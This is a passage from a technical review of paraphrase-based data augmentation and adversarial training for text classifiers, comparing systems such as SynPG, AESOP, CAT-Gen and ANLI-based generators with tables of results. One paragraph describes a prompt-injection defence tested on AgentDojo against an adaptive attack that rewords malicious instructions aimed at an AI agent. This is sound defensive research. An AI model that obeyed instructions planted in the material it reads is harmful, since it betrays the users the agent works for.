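Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word of the sentence, $\bar{x}$ is the unordered list and $p_x$ is the tree. To paraphrase, the user keeps the list and changes the tree. The list must be unordered because a network given the original order could copy the sentence and ignore the tree. Huang and Chang also hid 40% of the words at random during training, so that SynPG would learn to supply words the original doesn't contain.

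SynPG represents a sentence as a list of words, which does not record who did what to whom. Given "The dog chased the cat on the street" and a passive template, it produced "The dog was chased by the cat on the street." Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* to motivate their own system, AMRPG. It replaces the word list with an abstract meaning representation, a graph of the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. Two sentences that mean a man described a woman as a genius share one graph, even if one begins with the man and the other with the woman. AMRPG correctly kept the dog as the chaser, but it needs another trained parser to produce the graphs.

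Both studies added four paraphrases of each training example and then attacked the classifiers with SCPN. The tasks were SST-2 (sentiment), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and RTE (entailment). Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the broken rate, in per cent.

| Study and training data | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang, original data | 91.9 / 46.7 | 84.1 / 52.8 | 63.2 / 58.3 |
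| With SynPG paraphrases | 88.9 / 39.6 | 80.1 / 35.5 | 60.7 / 33.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, original data | 92.2 / 38.8 | 83.3 / 52.9 | 62.1 / 58.1 |
| With SynPG paraphrases | 91.5 / 38.5 | 80.6 / 42.2 | 61.7 / 40.3 |
| With AMRPG paraphrases | 91.6 / 36.7 | 80.6 / 38.3 | 58.8 / 39.3 |

Augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 4.0 points. On MRPC and RTE it also lowered the broken rate by 11 to 24 points, which seems worthwhile if rephrased inputs are common. On SST-2 the benefit was much smaller, and SynPG's almost vanished in the second study. This may be because the second study gave each original example four times the weight of a paraphrase, which would protect clean accuracy but weaken the augmentation's effect. AMRPG lowered the broken rate more than SynPG on all three tasks, though on RTE by only one point and with clean accuracy 2.9 points lower.

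The attacks in these tests used largely the same templates as the training paraphrases. The tests look harder than the one in 2018 because different systems wrote the two sets of paraphrases. AMRPG's four training templates are identical to the first four in the default list of OpenAttack, an open-source attack library that reimplements SCPN. Huang and colleagues attacked MRPC with the first three templates in SCPN's official script and the other two tasks with the first five. If the reimplementation preserves the original order, the training data covered every template used against MRPC and all but one of those used against SST-2 and RTE, so the classifiers faced mostly familiar rearrangements in slightly different words.

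### Choosing templates automatically

Huang and Chang note that SynPG is limited because its templates must be supplied by hand. Sun, Ma and Peng (2021) addressed this in *AESOP* with a system that looks up suitable templates for each sentence. The system finds the sentences in a paraphrase collection whose parse trees most resemble the input's, then samples from the forms their paraphrases took, in proportion to each form's frequency. This makes it less likely that a long sentence with several clauses will be forced into a noun phrase.

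To see how much the choice of templates mattered, Sun and colleagues had people judge 500 paraphrases from each system on each of two datasets. They ran AESOP once with SCPN's ten fixed templates and once with templates AESOP selected.

| Paraphraser and templates | Valid, Quora questions | Valid, ParaNMT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN, fixed | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP, fixed | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP, chosen per sentence | 65.0% | 70.6% |

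Choosing templates for each sentence helped, but changing the network that generates the sentence helped more. AESOP builds on BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, whereas SCPN learned English from its paraphrase pairs.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test that the earlier studies lacked. They trained BERT on SST-2 and RTE, paraphrased the development sentences with AESOP, and collected the paraphrases that BERT got wrong although it had classified the originals correctly. Crowdworkers relabelled all of these, so the correct answers no longer depended on the paraphrases keeping their original labels. The researchers then retrained BERT with paraphrases from each system and measured its accuracy.

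| Paraphrases added to training | SST-2, original | SST-2, collected | RTE, original | RTE, collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 18.6% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| SCPN | 89.7% | 46.5% | 68.6% | 49.6% |
| SynPG | 85.3% | 47.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| AESOP | 91.1% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The first row is the most surprising. The collected sets contain only paraphrases that BERT got wrong according to the old labels, so its accuracy should be zero if the crowdworkers kept those labels. On RTE it was 46.9%. Since RTE has only two labels here, the workers must have reversed the label of nearly half the paraphrases. Some reversals may be mistakes, as all three workers agreed on only 71% of the RTE examples. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the large RTE improvements reported for SynPG and AMRPG, which depend on assumed labels.

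On SST-2, training on SCPN or SynPG paraphrases helped against AESOP paraphrases almost as much as training on AESOP's own. This is evidence that the protection can extend to an unseen rule. On RTE, SCPN and SynPG added less than three points, while AESOP added 11.5. But the SST-2 gains are probably inflated. Sun and colleagues selected the collected sentences because one trained BERT had misclassified them, and a second BERT trained on the same data would probably get some of them right by chance. Retraining without paraphrases would have shown how much of the 28-point gain was due to this selection, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

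### Paraphrases from large language models

These systems are now mostly of historical interest as paraphrasers, because a researcher in 2026 can ask a general-purpose language model to reword a text without a parser or template. The rule for preserving the label now goes in the prompt. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a benchmark of augmentation methods, instructs the model to keep the meaning and the emotional tone. This suits an emotion classifier, but a classifier of formality or authorship would need a different instruction.

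Many studies of such paraphrases address scarce data rather than attacks. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025), for example, compares the two methods for emotion classification. Studies of robustness mainly involve detection problems, where someone has a reason to reword a text until it evades detection.

Detectors of machine-written text are an obvious use for paraphrased training data, because a writer can run the text through a paraphraser to avoid detection. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that detectors trained without paraphrases did much worse on paraphrased text, while detectors trained on text paraphrased once held up even when the test text had been paraphrased twice. Adding a second round to the training data improved accuracy only marginally. This is encouraging, but a second round of paraphrasing is more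 of the same kind of change, not a new kind. Paraphrasing also creates an unusual labelling problem for this task, because a person's writing is no longer purely human once a language model rewords it, however well it keeps the meaning.

Filters are also still in use. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text, trains on paraphrases from the language model Flan-T5 and keeps only those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. In preliminary experiments, lower thresholds let through paraphrases that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. SCPN's designers had to make the same choice eight years earlier and set the threshold at 0.7, using a different embedding model.

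SheepDog, a fake-news detector built on RoBERTa, trains on articles that a language model has rewritten in the styles of different publishers. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tests detection under a new rule, which changes the articles' sentiment instead of their style. A language model made real test articles more negative and fake ones more positive, with instructions to leave the facts alone. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of each class's articles that a detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns an article to that class.

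| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, altered | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |

SheepDog's training on changes of style gave it partial protection against changes of sentiment. It lost 11.5 points on PolitiFact, which covers political claims, while the ordinary detector lost 21.5. On GossipCop, which covers celebrity news, the losses were 6.4 and 16.1. But when Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote all the GossipCop articles in a neutral tone, SheepDog classified almost everything as fake and recognised only 7.3% of the real articles. Its F1 score fell to 39.6, while an ordinarily fine-tuned detector scored 70.4.

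Tahmasebi and colleagues' detector, AdSent, is trained on neutral rewrites. It scored 78.3 on the neutral GossipCop articles, and on PolitiFact it also beat SheepDog by about four or five points against the style changes SheepDog was trained for. These gains may not come from training on neutral rewrites, because AdSent also uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much larger model than RoBERTa, and its standard procedure neutralises each incoming article before classifying it. Either could account for the difference. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so a five-point lead amounts to four or five articles.

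The prompt's instruction to preserve the facts did not always work. One expert checked ten articles for each target sentiment and found no factual changes in the neutral versions. The negative versions were the worst of the three. The facts were unchanged in 70% of them, and most of the failures were altered quotations.

The best recent result for plain paraphrasing comes from a defence against prompt injection. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a classifier that removes malicious sentences from material before an AI agent reads it. They had a language model paraphrase the malicious training sentences without reference to the classifier, so this is data augmentation, although they call it adversarial training. They tested the classifier against an attack that keeps rewording its instructions according to how the defended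 agent responds.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, this attack succeeded 52.5% of the time without a defence and 8.0% with the classifier trained on unparaphrased text. Training on paraphrases could reduce this to zero, though the agent then completed modestly fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues were surprised that such simple training data protected against a far stronger attack. The attack also rewords text, however, so the classifier faced a new search method but not a new family of attacks. The researchers also had to choose how much weight to give the paraphrases, and the best choice depended on the application. In banking tasks, a high weight reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of usefulness, while in tasks involving GitHub it made the agent less useful and barely improved security.

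*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that paraphrases brought only weak and inconsistent gains for models that score texts, such as search rankers. A possible improvement is to choose training paraphrases partly by the classifier's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2024) used a language model both to write restyling prompts and to carry them out, and favoured prompts whose results were hardest for the detector to classify. Nobody has to list the styles in advance, but the method is no longer augmentation, because the detector's errors help to select the training data.

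## Can a language model that is told the label write better training examples?

SCPN and its successors were not given the label of the text they reworded, so anyone training on their output had to assume that the original label still applied. A label-conditioned language model takes the desired label as part of its input. If such a model reliably wrote positive reviews when asked for them, designers could allow much larger changes than synonym swaps and drop many of the filters that keep an altered text close to its original.

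### Three ways to supply the label

*Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2018) builds on BERT's ability to fill in blanks. If we hide the last word of "this actor is good", ordinary BERT may suggest "bad" or "boring", and the altered sentence would go into the training data still labelled positive.

BERT represents each token as the sum of three embeddings, one for the word, one for its position and one for its segment, meaning whether it belongs to the first or second of two sentences. The segment embedding has no connection with sentiment or any other label. Wu and colleagues replaced it with an embedding of the label and continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on labelled sentences, so that it learned to estimate

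$$p(t_i \mid y,\; S \setminus \{t_i\})$$

where $t_i$ is the hidden word, $S \setminus \{t_i\}$ is the rest of the sentence and $y$ is the label. To make a new example, their program hides one or two random words and lets BERT refill them. Across six classification tasks, these sentences improved classifiers more than WordNet synonyms did, and more than the words ordinary BERT supplied.

Not every language model has segment embeddings. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, therefore tried something simpler, which was to write the label in front of the text as an ordinary word. They did this with three kinds of model:

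- BERT refills hidden words, as before.
- BART receives the label and a sentence with 40% of its words hidden, and writes out the whole sentence. One blank can stand for several words.
- GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, receives the label and the first three words of a real example and carries on from there. Given only the label, it had trouble sticking to it.

Kumar and colleagues simulated a shortage of data by keeping ten training examples per class, then added one generated example for each original example. They also trained a separate classifier on all the available data and used it to check how often the generated texts had the right label. SST-2 is the film-review task, and TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for.

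| Generator | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 labels kept | TREC accuracy | TREC labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | – | 48.6% | – |
| Back-translation, without the label | 57.5% | 96.7% | 66.2% | 94.9% |
| BERT | 56.1% | 96.7% | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-2 | 55.4% | 68.3% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| BART | 57.7% | 90.7% | 67.3% | 80.2% |

Giving a model the label did not guarantee that its text would match. GPT-2's text matched the label 68% of the time on a task with two labels, where guessing would give 50%. Back-translation, which never sees the label, preserved it as often as BERT did. Cleaner labels did not always mean better training data, since BART's examples were the most useful even though a fifth of its TREC questions had the wrong label. These differences are small, though, and the accuracies typically varied by six to ten points between repetitions.

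Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, dealt with GPT-2's unreliability by generating ten times as many sentences as they needed and filtering them. Their method, LAMBADA, gives GPT-2 only the label. A classifier trained on the original examples then discards every sentence it would label differently and, from the rest, keeps those it is most confident about. With five training examples per class, this raised BERT's accuracy on ATIS, a set of queries about flights, from 53.3% to 75.7%. On two other datasets the gains were 4.0 and 1.4 points. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues think ATIS benefited most because its classes are very uneven in size and LAMBADA could add examples to the rare ones.

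They also stripped the requested labels from the generated sentences to test how much the labels contributed. BERT still reached 73.2%, so most of its gain came from having more sentences. But two weaker classifiers lost about ten points without the labels.

LAMBADA's filter keeps the sentences that the classifier already handles best, which is the opposite of what adversarial training does. This suits its purpose, since all three methods aimed to make up for scarce training data. Their experiments measured clean accuracy and did not test the resulting classifiers against attacks.

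### Changing something the label doesn't depend on

Another approach is to tell the generator to change an attribute that should not affect the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this with Amazon reviews in *CAT-Gen*. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative, and they chose to vary the product category, because a positive review should stay positive if its subject changes from a knife to a phone case.

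CAT-Gen first learns to copy reviews. A category classifier then steers it towards writing the same review about a different kind of product. For each review, the attack tries every other category and keeps the version on which the sentiment classifier has the highest loss, so training on the results is adversarial training. In one successful attack, praise for an "amazing knife" became praise for an "amazing case". The new version also mentions an "only problem" that wasn't in the original, so the generator changed more than the product. Wang and colleagues assumed that the sentiment stayed the same.

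They then trained classifiers on the outputs of each of three attacks and tested every classifier on stored texts from all three. The genetic attack, like TextFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms.

| Tested on | Nothing added to training | TextFooler texts added | Genetic attack texts added | CAT-Gen texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| TextFooler texts | 84.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
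| Genetic attack texts | 82.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| CAT-Gen texts | 49.3% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |

Training on CAT-Gen's examples protected the classifier almost completely against CAT-Gen but hardly at all against synonym swaps. Training on synonym swaps also did little against CAT-Gen. The test was fairly easy, because it reused texts that had fooled an earlier copy of the classifier instead of running a fresh attack on each retrained one. Retraining without any new data was enough to classify 83% to 85% of the synonym attacks correctly.

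CAT-Gen replaces the synonym list with one human decision about which attribute to vary. That decision is easy for product reviews, but the method needs data labelled by attribute (here, 60,000 reviews per category), and the defence covers only one kind of change.

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did not prescribe what kind of change to make to a text. They took two copies of a trained sentiment classifier and kept one fixed. A generator learned to reproduce Yelp reviews with changes that raised the fixed copy's loss, while the second copy trained on both the original and generated reviews. "Grey-box" means that the attacker needs access to the classifier while training the generator but not afterwards. The generator kept changing during training but attacked a frozen classifier, so the method falls somewhere between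 offline and online adversarial training.

The easiest way to change a sentiment classifier's answer is to change the sentiment of the text. When two annotators checked a small sample from an early version of the generator, only 12% of the texts clearly kept the original sentiment, and for 80% the annotators couldn't tell. In the final version, Xu and colleagues raised the share that clearly kept the sentiment to 68%. Most of the improvement came from training the generator to make the classifier wrong by a small margin rather than with high confidence, and from giving it the kind of synonym-adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses, which reintroduced hand-written knowledge of synonyms.

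| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after grey-box training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| The generator itself | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| HotFlip (word swaps guided by gradients) | 75.3% | 97.1% |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| TYC (also guided by gradients) | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The large gain against HotFlip is evidence that the training also protects against attacks other than the generator's own. But the other two outside attacks remained almost as effective as before, and it isn't obvious why HotFlip was the exception. Surprisingly, when Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on HotFlip's own output, its accuracy against HotFlip fell to 61.2%. They suspect that HotFlip's texts were too poor to learn from.

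A few tasks avoid the labelling problem by definition. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) trains a detector of machine-written text against a generator that keeps rewriting its inputs. Every rewrite counts as machine-written, even if the original was human, so rewriting can't make the label wrong. But the generator adds texts only to the machine-written class, so the training has to give them less weight to keep the detector from becoming biased.

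### Asking people to attack

In all of these methods, a designer still partly decides how the text may change. The alternative is to have people write attacks, changing whatever they like, and train on those.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people wrote 1,000 messages in each of three rounds to fool a classifier of offensive messages, which was then trained on them before the next round. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), summarising this kind of work, reports that people found models trained over several such rounds harder to fool than models trained on ordinary data. In question answering, the benefits varied with the models involved.

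The best-known collection is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built for textual entailment. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure was as follows:

1. A crowdworker sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
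2. The worker writes a hypothesis that deserves that label, and sees the probabilities the model gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times later.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check the label, and Nie and colleagues discard the example if they can't confirm it.
5. At the end of the round, the researchers train a stronger model and start again.

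In one example, the passage says that a journalist was assassinated, and the hypothesis says that another person "laid waste to" the journalist. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it. No synonym list would produce this example, nor would any of the templates in the previous section.

The first round targeted BERT, and the second and third targeted groups of RoBERTa models. The first two rounds used only passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction and speeches. People took an average of 199 seconds to produce a confirmed success in the first round and 355 in the second, not counting the checkers' time. The training sets also include failed attempts, such as the roughly 70% of first-round examples that BERT answered correctly.

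Training BERT on the first round's examples did not protect it well against later rounds. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, it scored 44.2% on the first round's test set, 32.6% on the second's and 29.3% on the third's. Each test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so guessing would give 33%.

### Imitating the attackers

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could add useful examples to one round of human attacks. They used the 16,946 training examples from ANLI's first round and built two generators based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They chose T5 because it is no better at entailment than the BERT classifier they wanted to defend, so any improvement would have to come from the new examples and not from a more capable model.

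Direct Imitation, or DI, is the simpler of the two. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the human attacks, training it to produce the human-written hypothesis from the premise and the label. They then ran it on the same premises and labels to produce up to 100 new hypotheses for each. In one example, the premise described a 1996 film that had a very limited release, and the requested label was "contradiction". DI wrote that the film "was widely released in 1994". The label is correct, but the BERT classifiers misclassified the example.

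DI often misses the requested label, so the second method, Imitation + Controlled Exploration (ICE), adds a steering mechanism:

1. Fine-tune T5 to write the human hypothesis from the premise, and also to predict the label of a complete pair.
2. Freeze T5 and train a small, single-layer classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Give T5 a premise. Before each new token, adjust T5's parameters in ten small steps that make the desired label more probable according to the small classifier.
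4. When the hypothesis is complete, restore T5's old parameters and move to the next example.

The adjustments in step 3 reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the small classifier's loss on the desired label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the text departs from the human hypothesis. Sinha and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for ANLI. For hate speech they used −1.5, which rewards departures from the human text.

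The weak point is the small classifier, which has to recognise the right label for examples that people wrote to be difficult. ICE gets round this by generating from the same human examples that it trained on, so it mostly recombines their phrases. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about the growing population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

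Neither generator uses the classifier that will train on its output, so this report counts the generated texts as data augmentation, even though they imitate examples that people wrote while searching for a model's errors. The generators don't follow rules about permitted changes, but the instructions given to the crowdworkers serve some of the same purpose. Someone also has to decide which part of the input attackers may change, which here is the hypothesis.

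### Results on later human attacks

Sinha and colleagues started with a BERT classifier already trained on ordinary entailment data and the first round of human attacks. They then added examples from each generator and measured accuracy on all three rounds. For controls, they trained DI and ICE on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary entailment datasets, instead of the human attacks.

| Added examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
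|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| DI, ordinary data (control) | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE, ordinary data (control) | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| DI, human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

DI and ICE improved accuracy on all three rounds. The gains of seven to eleven points on the later rounds matter most, because those attacks were new to both the generators and the classifier. Training longer on the human examples didn't produce a similar gain.

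When Sinha and colleagues trained the classifier on the real second round, which has another 45,460 examples of human attacks, it scored 41.6% on round 2 and 38.4% on round 3. ICE did about as well with the first round alone. Generated examples still helped after the second round was added, as ICE trained on both rounds raised accuracy on round 3 from 38.4% to 42.8%.

Still, 40% to 43% is a low score when guessing gives 33%, and the best classifier gets more than half of the human attacks wrong. The ICE control's apparent gain over the classifier with no added examples on rounds 2 and 3 may not be a real improvement, because its scores are within a point of 33% on every round, which is what a classifier would get without using the text.

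The controls don't quite isolate the value of human attacks, either. As Nie and colleagues point out, SNLI's premises are very short because they come from image captions, whereas ANLI's are several sentences long and mostly from Wikipedia. A generator trained on first-round attacks therefore gives the classifier more practice with Wikipedia passages as well as with adversarial hypotheses. A better control would use non-adversarial hypotheses about the same passages.

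Clean accuracy on MNLI fell sharply, from 86% before any attacks to 77% after the first round of human examples, then to 69% with DI and 66% with ICE. Part of this loss may be avoidable, since BERT kept an accuracy of 86% on MNLI when Nie and colleagues trained it on the ordinary data and the first-round attacks together.

The TextFooler result is harder to trust. After training on TextFooler's examples, the classifier scored 7% on MNLI. A classifier that had learned nothing would get about a third of the answers right, so one that scores 7% must be systematically choosing wrong labels. Bad training labels could conceivably cause this, but so could a mistake in how the experiment encoded the labels. I would not conclude from this one run that synonym swaps harm robustness to human attacks, though it gives no sign that they help.

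### Did the labels matter?

Sinha and colleagues rated 100 examples from each generator and found that the label was correct for 51% of TextFooler's examples, 39% of DI's and 78% of ICE's. In one example, TextFooler changed the director of a film to its "headmaster".

DI's figure is close to chance, since random labels would be right about a third of the time, so giving T5 the label achieved very little. DI's examples were still far more useful than TextFooler's. Other common measures of quality were no better at predicting usefulness. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, compared with 76% for DI's, and its texts were also more similar overall to the second round of human attacks.

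Sinha and colleagues' results support the claim that a method with cleaner labels can still be less useful than one that imitates real attackers, but they don't show that wrong labels are harmless. ICE had the cleanest labels and also the best results on rounds 1 and 2. Three generators are too few to establish whether label noise matters in general, and none of the calculated correlations is statistically significant.

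DI's examples help even though most of them are mislabelled, which Sinha and colleagues find surprising and say needs more research. For ICE, whose labels are mostly correct, they suggest that seeing the same phrases in slightly different contexts helps the classifier learn what the human attacks have in common. With DI, the training procedure may have limited the harm from wrong labels. The researchers kept the version of the classifier that did best on human-written validation examples. When DI supplied 50 generated texts for every human one, the classifier usually reached that point after seeing only about 30% of the generated texts.

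### How many human attacks does it take?

Human attacks are expensive, so Sinha and colleagues also trained DI on smaller samples of them. They generated 10,000 examples each time.

| Human attacks used to train DI | Generated examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
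| 1,024 | 10,000 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| 8,192 | 10,000 | 44.5% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| All 16,946 | 10,000 | 41.8% | 32.3% | 36.3% |
| All 16,946 | 850,000 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

With 500 human examples, the classifier did worse on round 2 than it did without a generator, although the paper describes the method as working with that few. With 1,024 or more, DI helped on both later rounds in nearly every run.

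The last two rows come from a separate experiment on the number of generated examples. With 10,000 generated examples, using all the human attacks was no better than using 1,024. The paper's table of sample sizes appears to show a large gain from this final increase in human data because its row for all the human attacks repeats the figures from the run with 850,000 generated examples. Generating more text seems to have mattered more, but only up to a point, as accuracy fell again on all three rounds with 1.6 million examples.

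Only the generator trained on fewer human attacks. The classifier had already trained on all 16,946, so the experiment also doesn't show how well someone would do if they collected just 1,024 from crowdworkers.

### Hate speech

The second test used a hate-speech dataset from Dynabench, a platform where people write examples to fool a current model. The dataset has four rounds. The first is ordinary data, and people wrote the other three to attack successive RoBERTa classifiers. Sinha and colleagues trained on the first two rounds and generated new examples from the second. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

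| Added examples | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| DI | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

DI and ICE both helped on the round they imitated. On the later rounds, DI made no clear difference, and ICE's gains of 0.02 were about as large as their standard errors (0.024 on round 3 and 0.018 on round 4). The evidence that imitation protects against future attacks therefore comes almost entirely from ANLI.

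The dataset may be a poor fit for DI. After writing a successful attack, people edited it slightly to create a partner with the opposite label. DI trained on these pairs and often produced text close to the partner, with the wrong label. The small edits could also explain why TextFooler and BERT-Attack helped a little on round 2, since swapping a few words resembles the human writers' edits.

### Attacks that nobody aimed at the new classifiers

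Some of ANLI's test data comes from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. But the same kind of crowdworkers wrote all three rounds, using the same interface and much the same instructions. A generator that imitates the first round therefore has an advantage on the other two.

More importantly, the people who wrote the later rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa models and never saw a classifier trained with DI or ICE. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fresh attacks to future work. In practice, attackers would adapt to the new classifier. They might quickly discover, for instance, that it does worse on ordinary sentences like those in MNLI, where it scored 11 points lower than a classifier trained on the human attacks alone.

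*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used a design that could be adapted to test this. Crowdworkers wrote entailment examples over many rounds, either against a model that the researchers updated after each round, against a model that stayed the same, or with no model. To test DI and ICE this way, one group of people would attack the classifier trained with generated examples and another group would attack the one trained without them. Researchers would then compare how long each group took per successful attack.

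### A newer generator and an older question

ToxiGAN (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) generates training examples for classifiers of toxic language. It has a separate generator for each category, such as racism or sexism, and a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the categories and to spot generated text. A large language model supplies neutral sentences. Each generator alternates between moving its output away from those sentences and making it look like real posts from its category. The "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to the contest between the generators and the discriminator. ToxiGAN does not search for errors in the classifier that will be trained on the examples, so it is data augmentation rather than adversarial training.

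Li and colleagues say they aim to improve robustness, but they never attack the classifiers. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) separates general robustness, which concerns natural, unintended variation, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause errors. ToxiGAN's experiments test performance on held-out posts from the same four datasets that supplied the training data, so they don't directly measure either kind of robustness.

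The experiments replaced half of each training set with generated texts. The scores below are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category), averaged over the four datasets.

| What filled the gap | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Back-translations | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted for toxic text | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, prompted with five examples per category | 54.8 | 56.5 |
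| ToxiGAN | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| The original real posts | 54.8 | 57.6 |

ToxiGAN gained about two points over no augmentation and less than one over Mistral, a language model with light moderation. With BERT, its examples worked better than the real posts they replaced, which suggests that differences of half a point don't mean much. GPT-4.1 nano made both classifiers worse. Li and colleagues think its safety training caused this, because the model tends to produce bland text when the requested label is "toxic".

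## What is gained by attacking the model while it trains?

Most of the training texts described so far came from procedures that ignored the classifier's errors. Searching for texts that the classifier gets wrong takes much more computation, and repeating the search as it learns takes even more. Ivgi and Berant measured the benefit by fixing the attack space and changing only how they picked training texts from it. Their experiment dates from 2021 and uses BERT and RoBERTa, but nobody seems to have published a better-controlled comparison for text since.

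### One synonym space for every method

Ivgi and Berant allowed only synonym swaps, which they took from an existing dictionary. Each swap also had to pass three filters:

- The new word has the same part of speech as the old one, according to an automatic tagger.
- The swap raises the text's perplexity under GPT-2 by no more than 25%. (Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text a low probability.)
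- The 15 words around the swap keep a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.7 to the original.

An altered text can combine any permitted swaps, as long as they change at most 10% of its words. That allows one swap in a ten-word sentence and 25 in an average IMDB review. The earlier figure of 2.27 × 10⁶⁴ versions per review seems to ignore this limit, but roughly 10³⁷ versions remain even when it is applied.

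Besides SST-2 and IMDB, the experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. BoolQ needed another rule because an attack using TextFooler's original filters had replaced "prime" with "incipient" in a paragraph meant to settle whether 1 is a prime factor of every number. Ivgi and Berant did not let attacks change the question, or its content words wherever they appeared in the paragraph.

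They then asked 25 graduate students to label original and altered texts, with two students per text. On IMDB, the students gave the correct label to 98% of the originals, 98% of randomly altered reviews and 96% of reviews altered by a search. The figures for SST-2 were 97%, 96% and 94%. On BoolQ they were 89%, 91.5% and 83.5%, so a few of the "errors" that the search found probably come from damaged paragraphs. Still, these labels are much more reliable than those of most attacks described earlier.

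### A search that can go back

On the 64-version review, greedy search missed the bad version because it started with "superb" and never went back to "splendid". Suppose swapping in "superb" lowers the model's confidence in "positive" to 0.60, and swapping in "splendid" lowers it to 0.65.

Ivgi and Berant's best-first search keeps a queue of the versions it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest confidence. If every version it reaches from "superb" scores above 0.65, it continues from the "splendid" version, which is then first in the queue.

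Trying every swap at every step would be too slow. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so one step would take about 350 runs of the model. Best-first search instead tries one random synonym in each position to estimate which positions matter, then tries the full list of synonyms only at a promising position, which takes about 100 runs. The search repeats this estimate after every swap, whereas TextFooler ranks the words once at the start. During training, Ivgi and Berant stopped each search after 1,000 runs.

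### Random, searched, offline and online

Data augmentation is the simplest defence in the experiment. For each training text, it adds one to twelve random versions from the attack space, without running the model on any of them.

The offline attacks add one version per text, which either TextFooler's search or best-first search finds.

The online attacks use the same two searches. Ivgi and Berant also tried a cruder online method, which draws 1,000 random versions of a text and keeps the one the current model handles worst.

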